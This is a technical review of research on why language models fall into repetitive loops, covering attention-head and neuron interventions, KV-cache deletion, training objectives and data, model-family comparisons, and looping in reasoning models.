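The attention heads provide stronger evidence. Mahaut and Franzon trained a mapping from each head's output to token scores, then compared the score of the loop's next token with that of the highest-scoring alternative. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, scored the loop's next token higher after both natural and induced prompts. After natural prompts, their preference for that token peaked abruptly in the second cycle, when the text had as many copies as the induced prompt contains from the start. This suggests that something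 else starts a natural loop and that the copying heads contribute once there is text to copy.

Other heads behaved differently in the two conditions. One head in layer 8 clearly promoted the loop after natural prompts but worked against it after induced ones, although the output was identical. A head in layer 10 was strongly active only after induced prompts. In natural loops, nearly all heads promoted the loop a little and none worked strongly against it. In induced loops, most heads were close to neutral and a few worked against the loop, more strongly with each cycle.

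Mahaut and Franzon did not switch any heads off, so these scores show what each head promotes but not how the model would behave without it. A head that promotes the loop may be unnecessary if many others promote it too. The contrast also depends on model size. In the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), the same two heads dominated in both conditions. The 6.9-billion-parameter model resembled the middle-sized one, but the researchers had to run it at reduced numerical precision.

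Finally, they replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling. After one natural prompt, a line advertising a free download of a superhero film, greedy decoding looped on a similar line about *Mortal Kombat*. With $p = 0.2$, the model looped on a different film, and with $p = 0.6$ it began a sentence about female leads in superhero films. After the induced prompt, the model repeated the *Mortal Kombat* line at every setting, even under pure sampling. Across the whole set, low values of $p$ hardly reduced repetition in either condition. But when the prompt contained several copies, induced loops kept nearly the same wording even at high values of $p$, while natural loops varied more.

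The confidence result is the least settled of the three. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Mahaut and Franzon's work as showing that prompt-induced repetition relies on a late-developing circuit with high confidence. This summary matches the high confidence in the later cycles of their 2025 experiment but not the low confidence at the start.

The differences between heads are a problem for any theory that traces all repetition to one circuit. Wang's team and Doan's team both used random token sequences to identify induction heads, a test that finds heads responding to copies already in the text. It probably misses the many small contributions that Mahaut and Franzon saw at the start of natural loops. Scaling down the copying heads might therefore stop a loop that a prompt has set up but do much less to prevent one that develops from ordinary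 prose.

### Changing a single neuron

Interventions on newer models are also evidence against a universal circuit. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often get stuck on long factual lists. They chose prompts that tend to cause repetition without asking for it. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, looped in seven of eight runs. In one run, the first 47 entries were mostly correct and the rest were all "Volans". The loop was not verbatim, because the numbering continued.

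The researchers ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the probability of the loop's next token, then permanently changed the model's weights and generated complete answers. Switching off the three highest-ranked neurons in one layer of E2B cut the loops in 128 texts from 13 to 4. Reversing the sign of a single neuron's output removed all the loops.

That success did not carry over to new prompts and random draws. In 96 further texts, the one-neuron edit reduced the number that looped only from 6 to 4, because it stopped loops in five texts but caused them in three others. The number of texts that ended naturally fell from 90 to 81. A two-neuron edit left fewer loops, but the share of correct list items fell from 80% to 70%.

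The table shows the main edit for each model, tested on 96 texts that were not used to choose the edit. For comparison, Lazaridis and colleagues made five random edits of the same size and kind in the same layers. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The 26B model has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

| Model | Parts changed | Loops before | Loops after | Better than all five random edits? |
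|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 | Only without thinking |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 | Yes |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 | No |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 | With thinking; too few loops without it |

The edits worked most clearly in E4B, where changing three of 430,080 neurons made a large difference. But all the loops occurred on four prompts that paraphrased the ones used to choose the edits. The two entirely new prompts caused no loops even in the unedited models, so there were none for the edits to prevent. General benchmarks showed no statistically detectable losses.

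The rankings also varied between loops. Among repeated loops on the same prompt, the lists of the 100 most important neurons overlapped by about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. If a fixed circuit produced every loop, the same neurons should rank highly each time. Lazaridis and colleagues therefore use the rankings only to suggest candidates and do not claim to have found a loop circuit.

Removing a loop also doesn't guarantee a finished answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, a 100-neuron edit cut the number of repetitive texts from 181 to 104 out of 400. It stopped the repetition in 111 texts, but 54 of those still ran to the length limit, and it made 34 others repetitive. When the two larger Gemma models had room for several thousand tokens, they often stopped repeating one phrase but kept correcting themselves about facts they could not recall, such as an episode title, which the edit could not supply.

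### Deleting the stored copies

A program can also break a loop without changing the model by deleting the keys and values of the tokens that the attention heads copy from. These are stored in the KV cache so that the model doesn't have to recompute them at each step. Once they are deleted, the heads cannot attend to those tokens, even though the user still sees them in the text.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, found that during a loop some heads fix their attention on the last stretch of text. They trace the stability of this state partly to how most current models encode position. The attention score depends on the distance between two tokens, not on where in the text they are. If a loop has a period of $P$ tokens and the queries and keys repeat with it, then

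$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P},$$

so the head has nearly the same scores as one cycle earlier. Some programs save memory by keeping only the tokens that receive the most attention. In a loop, that rule retains the repeated tokens and discards the more varied text that might lead out of it.

LoopGuard checks the last 256 tokens for low variety, high compressibility and a run of near-certain predictions. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the stored keys and values for the repeated text. It keeps the keys and values for the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the middle and some recent text outside the loop.

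The test prompts were designed to cause loops. One set asked for data from long, noisy news texts in a strict format, and the other told the model to draft, correct, expand and repeat. Under greedy decoding, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B looped in 94% to 100% of runs with the full cache and in 1% to 3% with LoopGuard.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because a text counted as a loop only if it ran almost to the 2,500-token limit and fell below the same thresholds for variety and compressibility that trigger LoopGuard. But the vocabulary also recovered on the data task. The share of distinct tokens in Qwen's output rose from 8.6% to 52.8% while the average length fell from 2,495 to 1,326 tokens, which works out to roughly 700 distinct tokens per text instead of 215. These measurements don't show whether the extracted data was correct. On a separate question-answering test,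 LoopGuard scored slightly higher than the full cache, 53.6 against 50.5.

### Starting a loop and keeping it going

A part of the network can sustain a loop without having started it, so what we can learn from an intervention depends on when it takes effect.

| Intervention | Origin of the repetition | When the change took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, heads scaled down | Requests to repeat a token | From the first generated token |
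| Hiraoka and Inui, neurons off | Continuations of random openings | At the start of the second copy |
| Hiraoka and Inui, neurons on | None before the change | After 50 tokens |
| Yao and colleagues, features off | Ordinary and list questions | Throughout the answer |
| Lazaridis and colleagues, weights edited | List questions chosen because they cause loops | Throughout the answer |
| Xu and colleagues, LoopGuard | Prompts designed to cause loops | After a program detected the loop |

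There is good evidence that copying sustains loops. LoopGuard acts only on existing loops and breaks them by removing the copies. The neurons Hiraoka and Inui identified respond to repetition that is already under way, and switching them off at that point ends some of it. Wang's experiment also supports this. Its scaling applied from the beginning, but the request and the supplied tokens had already started the repetition.

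LoopGuard's results also suggest that breaking a loop does not remove its original cause. The program intervened 4.8 times per text on average, typically between tokens 800 and 1,300, so the models often started repeating themselves again after it had cleared the stored copies.

Much less is known about how loops start. Forcing repetition neurons on can start a loop, but so can forcing random neurons on. The Gemma edits may prevent loops from starting, since they apply from the first token. In E2B, layers 13 to 15 most directly make the loop's next token more likely, but the edits that worked best were in layers 10 and 12. Lazaridis and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers where a model selects the next repeated token can differ from those where an edit keeps it out of the loop. The evidence comes from one model and mostly one prompt. Mahaut and Franzon's measurements at the start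 of natural loops point to many weak influences, which would be hard to remove by editing a few parts of the model.

Induction heads could also reduce the number of distinct words without causing a loop. Whenever "Ruth" appears, they make "Okafor" more likely and every other continuation less likely. Human writers repeat names too, so this would lower the vocabulary growth curve only if the model copied more than people do. Yao and colleagues ran the closest test, using a score that counts repeated single words. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the repetition features lowered the score for list questions from 0.28 under greedy decoding to 0.13, but top-p sampling alone lowered it to 0.14.

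## What training data, training objective and model family contribute

A transformer acquires copying heads only during training, as it learns to predict human text, so the underlying cause of repetition could be the loss that training minimizes, the text itself or the design of particular models. Researchers have argued for each of these causes, and although their conclusions conflict, their results conflict less.

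### The objective

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, blame repetition on the training objective, which is log loss for nearly all language models. They argue that log loss depends on the probabilities of all tokens, whereas greedy decoding uses only the most probable one, so training may leave the top choice wrong. They add that training with log loss leads to exposure bias, because the model never has to continue its own text during training.

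A 16-layer transformer trained on Wikipedia tended to repeat words even when humans had written all the preceding text. Its most probable next word had already occurred in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the word the human author used. Its top predictions included 11,600 different words, compared with 18,900 in the human text. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) reports similar results for a window of 64 tokens. Its figures imply that about 49% of top predictions were repeats, compared with 38% of the tokens in the human text.

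But a perfect model would show the same tendency. Suppose that at some point in a text people repeat a particular earlier word 40% of the time and otherwise choose among 60 new words with equal probability. A model with the right probabilities gives the earlier word 0.4 and each new word 0.01. Its top prediction is always a repeat, although people repeat only 40% of the time. The comparison explains why greedy decoding repeats itself, but it doesn't show that the model's probabilities are wrong.

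Welleck and colleagues' remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a penalty to the log loss. At each position $t$ the model minimizes

$$-\log p(x_t) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr),$$

where $x_t$ is the correct next token, $C_t$ contains every token that has already occurred except the correct one, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. With natural logarithms and $\alpha = 1$, a wrong repeat adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 10%, and 2.30 at 90%. The model pays nothing for predicting a repeat that the human author did write.

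A second version of the penalty applies to text the model generates. The model continues a 50-word passage for 100 words with greedy decoding, and training then lowers the probability of each word that belongs to a repeated sequence. This took only 1,500 updates to an already trained model, and about half of them used the penalty.

The table gives the results for 100-word continuations. The counts of distinct words pool all the continuations.

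| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy | Same, beam search | Distinct words, greedy | Same, beam search | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 10,800 | 9,500 | 25.6 |
| Penalty on human text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 13,200 | 11,700 | 26.9 |
| Penalty on generated text | 13.7% | 1.9% | 13,100 | 18,300 | 25.4 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 15,400 | 19,100 | 26.7 |
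| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | 19,800 | 19,800 | – |

The second penalty also worked on GPT-2, cutting repeated sequences from 50.6% to 4.2%. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the standard one in 82% of comparisons when both used beam search. They preferred it to top-p sampling from the standard model in only 59%, which was not statistically significant, though a small group of language researchers preferred it in 83%.

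With both penalties and greedy decoding, most of the repeated sequences are gone, but the vocabulary is still 22% smaller than in human text. Removing repetition of the verbatim kind therefore doesn't automatically restore the missing words. (Pooled counts from 100-word texts can't show how vocabulary grows within a long one.)

Welleck and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective "itself is at fault". The success of their remedy is weak evidence for this. Its second penalty acts on almost the same thing that the test measures, so it would have lowered the figure whatever had caused the repetition. *Learning to Break the Loop* showed that the penalty also leaves self-reinforcement in place. Models trained with the self-contrastive method, another change to training, could still get stuck under greedy decoding.

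The perplexity column is better evidence. The penalty on generated text cut greedy repetition from 44% to 14% and slightly lowered perplexity. Two models can therefore predict human text about equally well even though one repeats itself three times as much. This suggests that training on log loss does little to discourage looping, although it doesn't require it.

This criticism applies to log loss combined with greedy decoding or beam search. A model that minimized log loss perfectly would match human probabilities, so text drawn from it by pure sampling would repeat as often as human text does. With pure sampling, GPT-2 Large already came close to the human rate of loops at the end of short passages.

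### Words that many others lead to

In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020) attribute repetition to language itself. They argue that many different words predict the same next word with high probability, so a text easily returns to that word and repeats what came after it.

A word has high inflow when its probability of coming next, summed over all possible preceding words, is large. Inflow differs from frequency because a rare preceding word counts as much as a common one.

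Fu and colleagues simplify the mathematics by treating a language model as a Markov chain in which the next word depends only on the previous one. In the small example below, "other" stands for words that lead to the end of the text.

| After | Next word and its probability |
|---|---|
| the | king 0.6, city 0.4 |
| king | of 0.8, end 0.2 |
| city | in 0.8, end 0.2 |
| of | the 0.9, other 0.1 |
| in | the 0.9, other 0.1 |

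The word "the" has the highest inflow, 1.8. A text that has just reached "the" can return to it through "king of", with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.432, or through "city in", with a probability of 0.288. The chance of taking the same route twice in a row, as in "the king of the king of the", is 0.432² + 0.288², or 27%.

Now suppose "the" follows "of" and "in" only 45% of the time. Its inflow drops by half, and the chance of taking the same route twice drops to a quarter of its earlier value, about 7%, because both rounds have to pass through "the".

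Greedy decoding, by contrast, writes "the king of the king of" forever, before and after the change, unless some single other word becomes more likely than "the". Greedy decoding from any Markov chain must either end or loop. The vocabulary is finite, so a long enough text has to return to an earlier word, and the decoder then selects the same words as before. Inflow can influence which loop the text ends in, but greedy decoding would also loop in a chain without high-inflow words.

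Fu and colleagues measure a chain's tendency to repeat by

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{B^{2k}}{(\zeta n)^k}\right).$$

$B$ is the table of transition probabilities without the end of the text, $n$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $\zeta n$ is the average number of words that can follow a given word. The diagonal of $B^{2k}$ holds each word's chance of recurring after $2k$ steps, enough for two rounds of $k$ words. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal, and the division adjusts for the number of possible routes. The paper then derives upper limits on $R$, one of which grows with inflow, though a higher limit doesn't mean that $R$ itself is higher.

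The step from Markov chains to real models is weaker still. Fu and colleagues show that $R$ changes little if a real model's probabilities differ from the chain's by independent random amounts that average zero. Self-reinforcement violates this assumption because every copy of a sentence shifts the probabilities toward another copy. *Learning to Break the Loop* makes a related objection, that the theory does not analyze why models prefer to repeat a sentence immediately.

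Their remedy merges high-inflow pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which removes some of the common paths back. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia with this encoding and compared its output with top-p samples from an ordinary transformer. They adjusted the temperature so that both models' text was about as predictable as human text. Repeated snippets made up 29% of the text with the new encoding, compared with 37% without it. One sample with the new encoding still placed the same battalion in Operation Iraqi Freedom in four consecutive sentences, all dated 1971.

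### Repetition in the training text

Li and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. They took five collections, including Wikipedia articles, court opinions and scientific papers, and sorted the passages in each by the share of two-token sequences that repeat an earlier one. They divided each sorted collection into six parts with equal numbers of words, trained a small GPT-2 on each part and had the models continue the same test passages with greedy decoding.

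Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text. They also repeated themselves more than ten times as much as their training text did.

Sorting by repetition also sorts by kind of text, though. The most repetitive part of Wikipedia probably contains more sports results and other formulaic articles, which differ from the rest in many ways. The relationship also does not hold across collections. About 2.8% of two-token sequences repeat in the human-written court opinions and 3.6% in the Wikipedia articles, but the model trained on court opinions repeated itself more, at 52% compared with 47% for the model trained on Wikipedia.

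The stronger test keeps the whole collection and changes which tokens the model can attend to. When a pair of tokens occurs more than once in a training passage, repetition dropout hides its occurrences from the attention heads with a probability of 0.6. When they are hidden, the model has to predict the next token without them. Repetition dropout applies only during training, not when the model generates text. As a control, Li and colleagues hid the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

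| Training | Repeated four-token sequences, Wikipedia | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Repeated four-token sequences, web pages | Perplexity, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.6% | 22.0 | 67.9% | 80.4 |
| Random tokens hidden | 22.7% | 23.5 | 52.3% | 91.8 |
| Repeated tokens hidden | 2.1% | 28.3 | 11.1% | 107.0 |
| Human text | 0.3% | – | 0.6% | – |

Hiding repeated tokens reduced repetition far more than hiding random ones. Hiding repeated tokens also worked on a larger GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, cutting the repetition rate from 46% to 3.7%. These results are the best causal evidence for any training-based explanation.

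The drawback is a rise in perplexity, which on Wikipedia amounts to about 0.36 bits per token. A loss this large means that earlier occurrences of a word are useful for prediction. To see which ones, Li and colleagues examined 300 repeated pairs in human text. About half served a grammatical function, a quarter were related to the topic of the passage, and a quarter were stock expressions such as "pair of". Hiding the earlier occurrence made a standard GPT-2 noticeably worse at predicting the topic words but hardly affected its predictions for the other two groups. The model can predict "pair of" from general knowledge of English, but it needs the passage to predict an unusual name.

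Repetition dropout leaves the data unchanged but prevents the network from learning to rely on copies. The same outcome would also be expected if copying circuits cause loops, so the result does not show whether the loops come from the data or the network.

### Do the other explanations reduce to this one?

Li and colleagues claim that rival remedies work because they also reduce what the model learns from repetition. To test this, they applied two of the remedies only to repeated words: Fu and colleagues' merging of high-inflow pairs, and ScaleGrad, a method related to unlikelihood training that changes the training updates to lower the probability of words that have already occurred. The table shows the share of repeated two-token sequences in greedy continuations, which was 47.1% with standard training.

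| Remedy | Applied in full | Only to repeated words | To as many random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging high-inflow pairs | 41.9% | 43.6% | 52.4% |
| ScaleGrad | 12.5% | 17.5% | 23.0% |

There is good evidence that the effect attributed to inflow comes mostly from repetition in the training data. Merging only the repeated high-inflow pairs, which make up 8% of the training words, achieved most of the small improvement from merging all high-inflow pairs, which make up 31%. Merging random high-inflow pairs made repetition worse.

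The case for the objective is much weaker. ScaleGrad still achieved 70% of the full reduction when applied to a random selection of earlier words, compared with 85% when it targeted repeated words, so most of its benefit does not depend on choosing the repeated ones. Li and colleagues also point out that their own model, which hardly repeats itself, was trained on log loss too, so log loss alone isn't enough to cause severe repetition. But Welleck and colleagues showed that changing the objective can remove most of the repetition without changing the data, so repetitive data isn't enough either.

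Li and colleagues treat self-reinforcement as another by-product of repetitive training text. They cite as evidence that topic words in ordinary text are more probable at their second appearance than at their first, and that sample texts from the model with repetition dropout contain some repeats but no endless loops. They did not test the claim directly by giving that model many copies of a sentence and measuring the probabilities. In their experiments, DITTO, a training method designed to reverse self-reinforcement, cut repeated four-token sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%, whereas Xu's team, who invented it, had found a reduction by half in a larger model.

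The size of the exaggeration is also a problem for an explanation based on data alone. If a model only reproduced the repetition in its training data, its rate would be about 4%, not 47%. Another factor must amplify the repetition, and greedy decoding combined with self-reinforcement can do so. With top-p sampling, Xu's team found almost as little repetition in a standard model's text as in human text.

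### Larger models and instruction data

In Meta's OPT models, repetition under greedy decoding dropped sharply as the number of parameters rose to 6.7 billion. Further increases in size reduced it less, and the 66-billion-parameter model was still highly repetitive.

Li and colleagues suspected that chatbots loop less because instruction data contains little repetition. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three sets of examples and had it continue Wikipedia passages.

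| Further training | Repeated two-token sequences in the examples | Repeated two-token sequences in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia sentences | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia sentences alone | 10.3% | 54.1% |

The order agrees with their theory, but the last two sets have nearly the same rate of repetition, while the rates in the output differ by 12 points. A model trained on Alpaca also learns to give a complete answer and stop, which Wikipedia sentences don't teach it. Instruction tuning may reduce loops for that reason as much as because the instruction data has a low rate of repetition. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) notes that severe looping returned with reasoning models.

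### Two meanings of repeated data

Training data can be repetitive in two ways, which have opposite effects on copying. Li and colleagues measured the first kind, in which a word or phrase recurs within one passage. In the second kind, the data contains many copies of the same document, so the model is trained on it repeatedly.

Recurrence within a passage gives rise to induction heads. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained 60 small two-layer transformers on artificial text with the word-pair statistics of real web pages. They controlled how often an earlier token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it again. When 10% of tokens repeated earlier ones, induction heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. They never formed when it followed only 10% of the time, even if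 90% of tokens were repeats.

Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. In the earlier example, whether "Okafor" follows "Ruth" matters more than how often "Ruth" comes back. In experiments on real web text, the heads became stronger as more passages contained repeated pairs, and none formed when only 30% did. Ordinary writing is full of names and technical terms that recur with the same continuation, so developers could hardly remove the repetition that produces these heads without removing much of what makes text coherent.

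For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained transformers on 100 billion tokens each. Most of the tokens were unique, and the rest were many copies of a small sample of documents. In one case, repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model predict new text only as well as a model half its size. The damage was worst at an intermediate number of copies. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the model can memorize the sample at that point, but uses much of its capacity to do so.

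Repeated training data harmed copying most. The copying test used the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book, repeated 11 times. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repetitions, models did as badly on this test as models with a third of their parameters. On new text, the harm was equivalent to losing at most 15% of their parameters. Induction heads also weakened disproportionately.

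In the worst-affected models, extra copies of the paragraph did not make the next copy easier to predict, so self-reinforcement had disappeared. Such a model might loop less than an unaffected one, or it might loop more because it is worse at predicting text in general. Hernandez and colleagues did not measure repetition in generated text, so their results don't show which. Removing duplicate documents from the training data should not be expected to weaken a model's tendency to copy, and may strengthen it.

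### Models with the same data and different endings

Differences in behavior between models of similar size trained on the same data would show that training data doesn't decide everything. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, looked for such differences with a deliberately simple procedure. It gives a model two random tokens, takes the most probable next token, then gives the model only the latest two tokens and repeats. Vera Zúñiga ran this from 96 random starts in each of 17 published models and recorded how often the output settled into repeating a single token.

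Seven of the models were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of English text, and fall into two groups of similar size. Pythia and GPT-Neo are transformers. RWKV is a recurrent network and Mamba is a state-space model, and both compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary instead of attending to every token.

| Parameters | Model | Paths that settle on a self-repeating token | Paths that end at the model's most common endpoint |
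|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 million | Pythia | 46% | 45% |
| | RWKV | 1% | 52% |
| | Mamba | 1% | 82% |
| About 150 million | Pythia | 43% | 43% |
| | GPT-Neo | 5% | 46% |
| | RWKV | 0% | 47% |
| | Mamba | 0% | 57% |

Pythia models of every size tested from 70 million to 1 billion parameters often settled on one token, while GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion hardly ever did. Model size therefore doesn't explain the difference. Nor does the transformer architecture, since GPT-Neo is also a transformer but behaves like RWKV and Mamba.

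Paths in all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models most often end at the line break, so the endpoints are more alike than the first column suggests. After a line break, Pythia predicts another one, so the path stays there, while GPT-Neo predicts something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests, as a hypothesis for others to test, that the training data may determine where paths lead and something about the network may determine whether they stay.

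The census did not support the inflow theory once token frequency was taken into account. In 12 of the 13 models that could be compared, the most common endpoint was among the top 10% of tokens by inflow, but common tokens tend to have high inflow anyway. Among the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the typical endpoint ranked at the 32nd percentile for inflow, where chance would put it at the 50th. Tests of three models on Spanish, Korean and Japanese text gave percentiles of 6, 16 and 96, so the Japanese model is an exception.

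A second comparison varied the training data, using two versions of Pythia, one trained on the Pile and the other on a copy with most duplicate documents removed. The share of paths that settled on one token was 46% in the first and 43% in the second. The difference is hard to interpret because the copy was smaller, so the second version was trained on much of it twice. The comparison also concerns repeated documents rather than repetition within a passage, so it provides little evidence for or against Li and colleagues' theory.

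### How little a two-token window shows

A rule that always picks the same next token after the same two tokens must eventually return to a pair it has already visited, and from then on it repeats itself. Given enough steps, every path in every model therefore ends in a loop, so the census does not measure how often models loop. Pythia and GPT-Neo differ in the length of their loops, which often consist of one token in Pythia and are longer in GPT-Neo.

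A window of two tokens also cannot capture self-reinforcement, because earlier repetitions of a sentence fall outside it. When Vera Zúñiga widened the window to 16 tokens, the share of paths that settled on one token fell to zero in four of six models. Putting nine fixed tokens in front of the starting pair moved a model from one class to another. In Zúñiga's earlier study, *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026), the differences between model families likewise appeared only at a radius of one or two tokens.

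The design is also observational. Models trained on the same collection may differ in their tokenizers, the order of the data and many details of training, any of which could determine whether one line break predicts another. Eight of the 17 models, from seven families, settled on one token, so Pythia was not the only family to do so, but it was the only one trained on the Pile. Vera Zúñiga says that none of this can refute an experiment that changed the training data and observed the result.

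Generated text confirms that the model family matters. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) had 16 models from four transformer families write up to 4,096 tokens from openings without a topic, such as "Actually,". They sampled from every model at temperature 1 and top-p with $p = 0.9$, and left out the formatting that normally marks where a user's message begins and ends. They counted a text as degenerate if a phrase of at least ten characters occurred five or more times in a row and filled at least 5% of the text.

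By this measure, 1.9% of the DeepSeek texts and 10.3% of the Qwen texts were degenerate, a more than fivefold difference between transformers. Over 96% of the repetitions ran to the length limit, as one would expect if top-p had removed the tokens that would have ended them. But the families differ in both training data and model size, which ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these figures which difference is responsible.

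### Is repetition specific to transformers?

Loops are not unique to transformers. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks fell into loops under greedy decoding, and Lippi and colleagues' LSTM did so at a temperature of 0.1. Any network that gives high probability to text it has just seen can loop if the decoding method always chooses the most probable continuation. Copying circuits may not be unique to transformers either. Vera Zúñiga cites a comparison of Pythia and Mamba at matched size that found their induction circuits largely similar.

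Transformers could still loop more often or more persistently than other networks. Repetition dropout, which restricts a transformer's access to earlier tokens during training, greatly reduces loops. But Li and colleagues applied it only to transformers, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much the architecture contributes to looping.

It is harder to judge whether the milder shortage of new words is specific to transformers. Only transformers showed it in the 2021 experiment, but they were also the best predictors. In a weaker network, invented words like those from Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii's LSTMs may hide a shortage of real ones.

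None of these studies compares vocabulary growth in long texts between transformers and other networks that have equal training data and equal perplexity. The models in Vera Zúñiga's census would be a good start because they are public, share a training collection and come in similar sizes. Researchers could generate several thousand long texts from each of Pythia, GPT-Neo, RWKV and Mamba with pure sampling and with top-p, remove invented words, and count distinct words instead of tokens because the tokenizers may differ. If the curves for RWKV and Mamba also fell below the human curve, the fall-off would not be specific to transformers. If only the curves for Pythia and GPT-Neo did, and their perplexities were no lower than those of the other two, the architecture would be the most likely cause.

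## Why reasoning models loop

Instruction tuning made loops less common in chatbots, but they returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. One reason is that even a tiny chance of falling into a loop at each token adds up over tens of thousands of tokens.

The training examples also matter. A good chain of thought often restates the problem, checks a result, or abandons an approach and starts again, while the polished answers in instruction data rarely do this. A model trained on such chains therefore learns that going back is a normal next step.

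In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) gave many models 700 problems of kinds that tend to cause loops, such as long square roots and logical paradoxes. They counted repeated digits and repeated sentences separately. Each row of the table compares an instruction-tuned model with a reasoning model of the same family and size that was trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model.

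| Family and size | Repeated sentences, instruction-tuned | Repeated sentences, reasoning | Repeated digits, instruction-tuned | Repeated digits, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.8% | 44.9% | 19.0% | 17.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0% | 37.1% | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 0.6% | 36.0% | 24.8% | 14.0% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 2.9% | 24.6% | 17.9% | 16.9% |

Repeated sentences are rare in the instruction-tuned models and common in the reasoning models, while repeated digits are about equally common in both. Greater length alone would probably have increased both kinds of repetition, so the reasoning models' habit of going back over what they have written also seems to contribute to the repeated sentences.

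### Students, teachers and hard problems

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Charilaos Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They generated 20 chains for each combination of problem, model and temperature. They counted a chain as looping if the same 30-gram, a sequence of 30 consecutive units of text, occurred at least 20 times.

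This definition is strict to avoid counting ordinary repetition as looping. Requiring only ten occurrences of a 10-gram raised the measured looping rate for one model, QwQ-32B, from 4% to 49%. Nearly all the extra cases inspected were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression.

The table shows the share of chains that looped at temperature 0, which is greedy decoding.

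| Model | Looping chains |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 76% |
| The same, 7 billion | 49% |
| The same, 32 billion | 37% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

The OpenThinker3 models were trained by distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from text written by a larger "teacher". A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the student's additional loops to errors in learning. The argument is sound, but it does not establish which errors in the student's probabilities cause the loops.

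Harder problems also caused more loops. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems by each model's accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 and compared the 20 hardest with the 20 easiest. At temperature 0, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its chains on hard problems and 13% on easy ones. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception, looping more on problems they could solve because they often found the answer and then got stuck announcing it, with sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text".

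Duan and colleagues' results largely agree with these for repeated sentences, the kind of loop typical of reasoning models. Within the Qwen3 family, repeated sentences fell from 10% at 8 billion parameters to 4% at 32 billion, while repeated digits rose from 19% to 26%. Repeated sentences also became less common with size in the distilled Qwen models. Duan and colleagues report no significant link between looping and model size overall, but that conclusion covers digits and sentences together, across many model families.

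### When going back is easier than going forward

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning could cause loops. They call one risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in a solution, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and goes back to restate something with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn, but the right step is hard because the student cannot distinguish it from four other steps that would be right in other problems.

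If the student put all 0.7 on one of these five steps, it would be wrong in four problems out of five, and log loss penalizes that heavily. With $n$ indistinguishable steps and a probability $p$ of going back, the average loss is

$$-p\log q_0 \;-\; \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i,$$

where $q_0$ is the student's probability of going back and $q_i$ its probability of taking step $i$. The loss is smallest when

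$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}.$$

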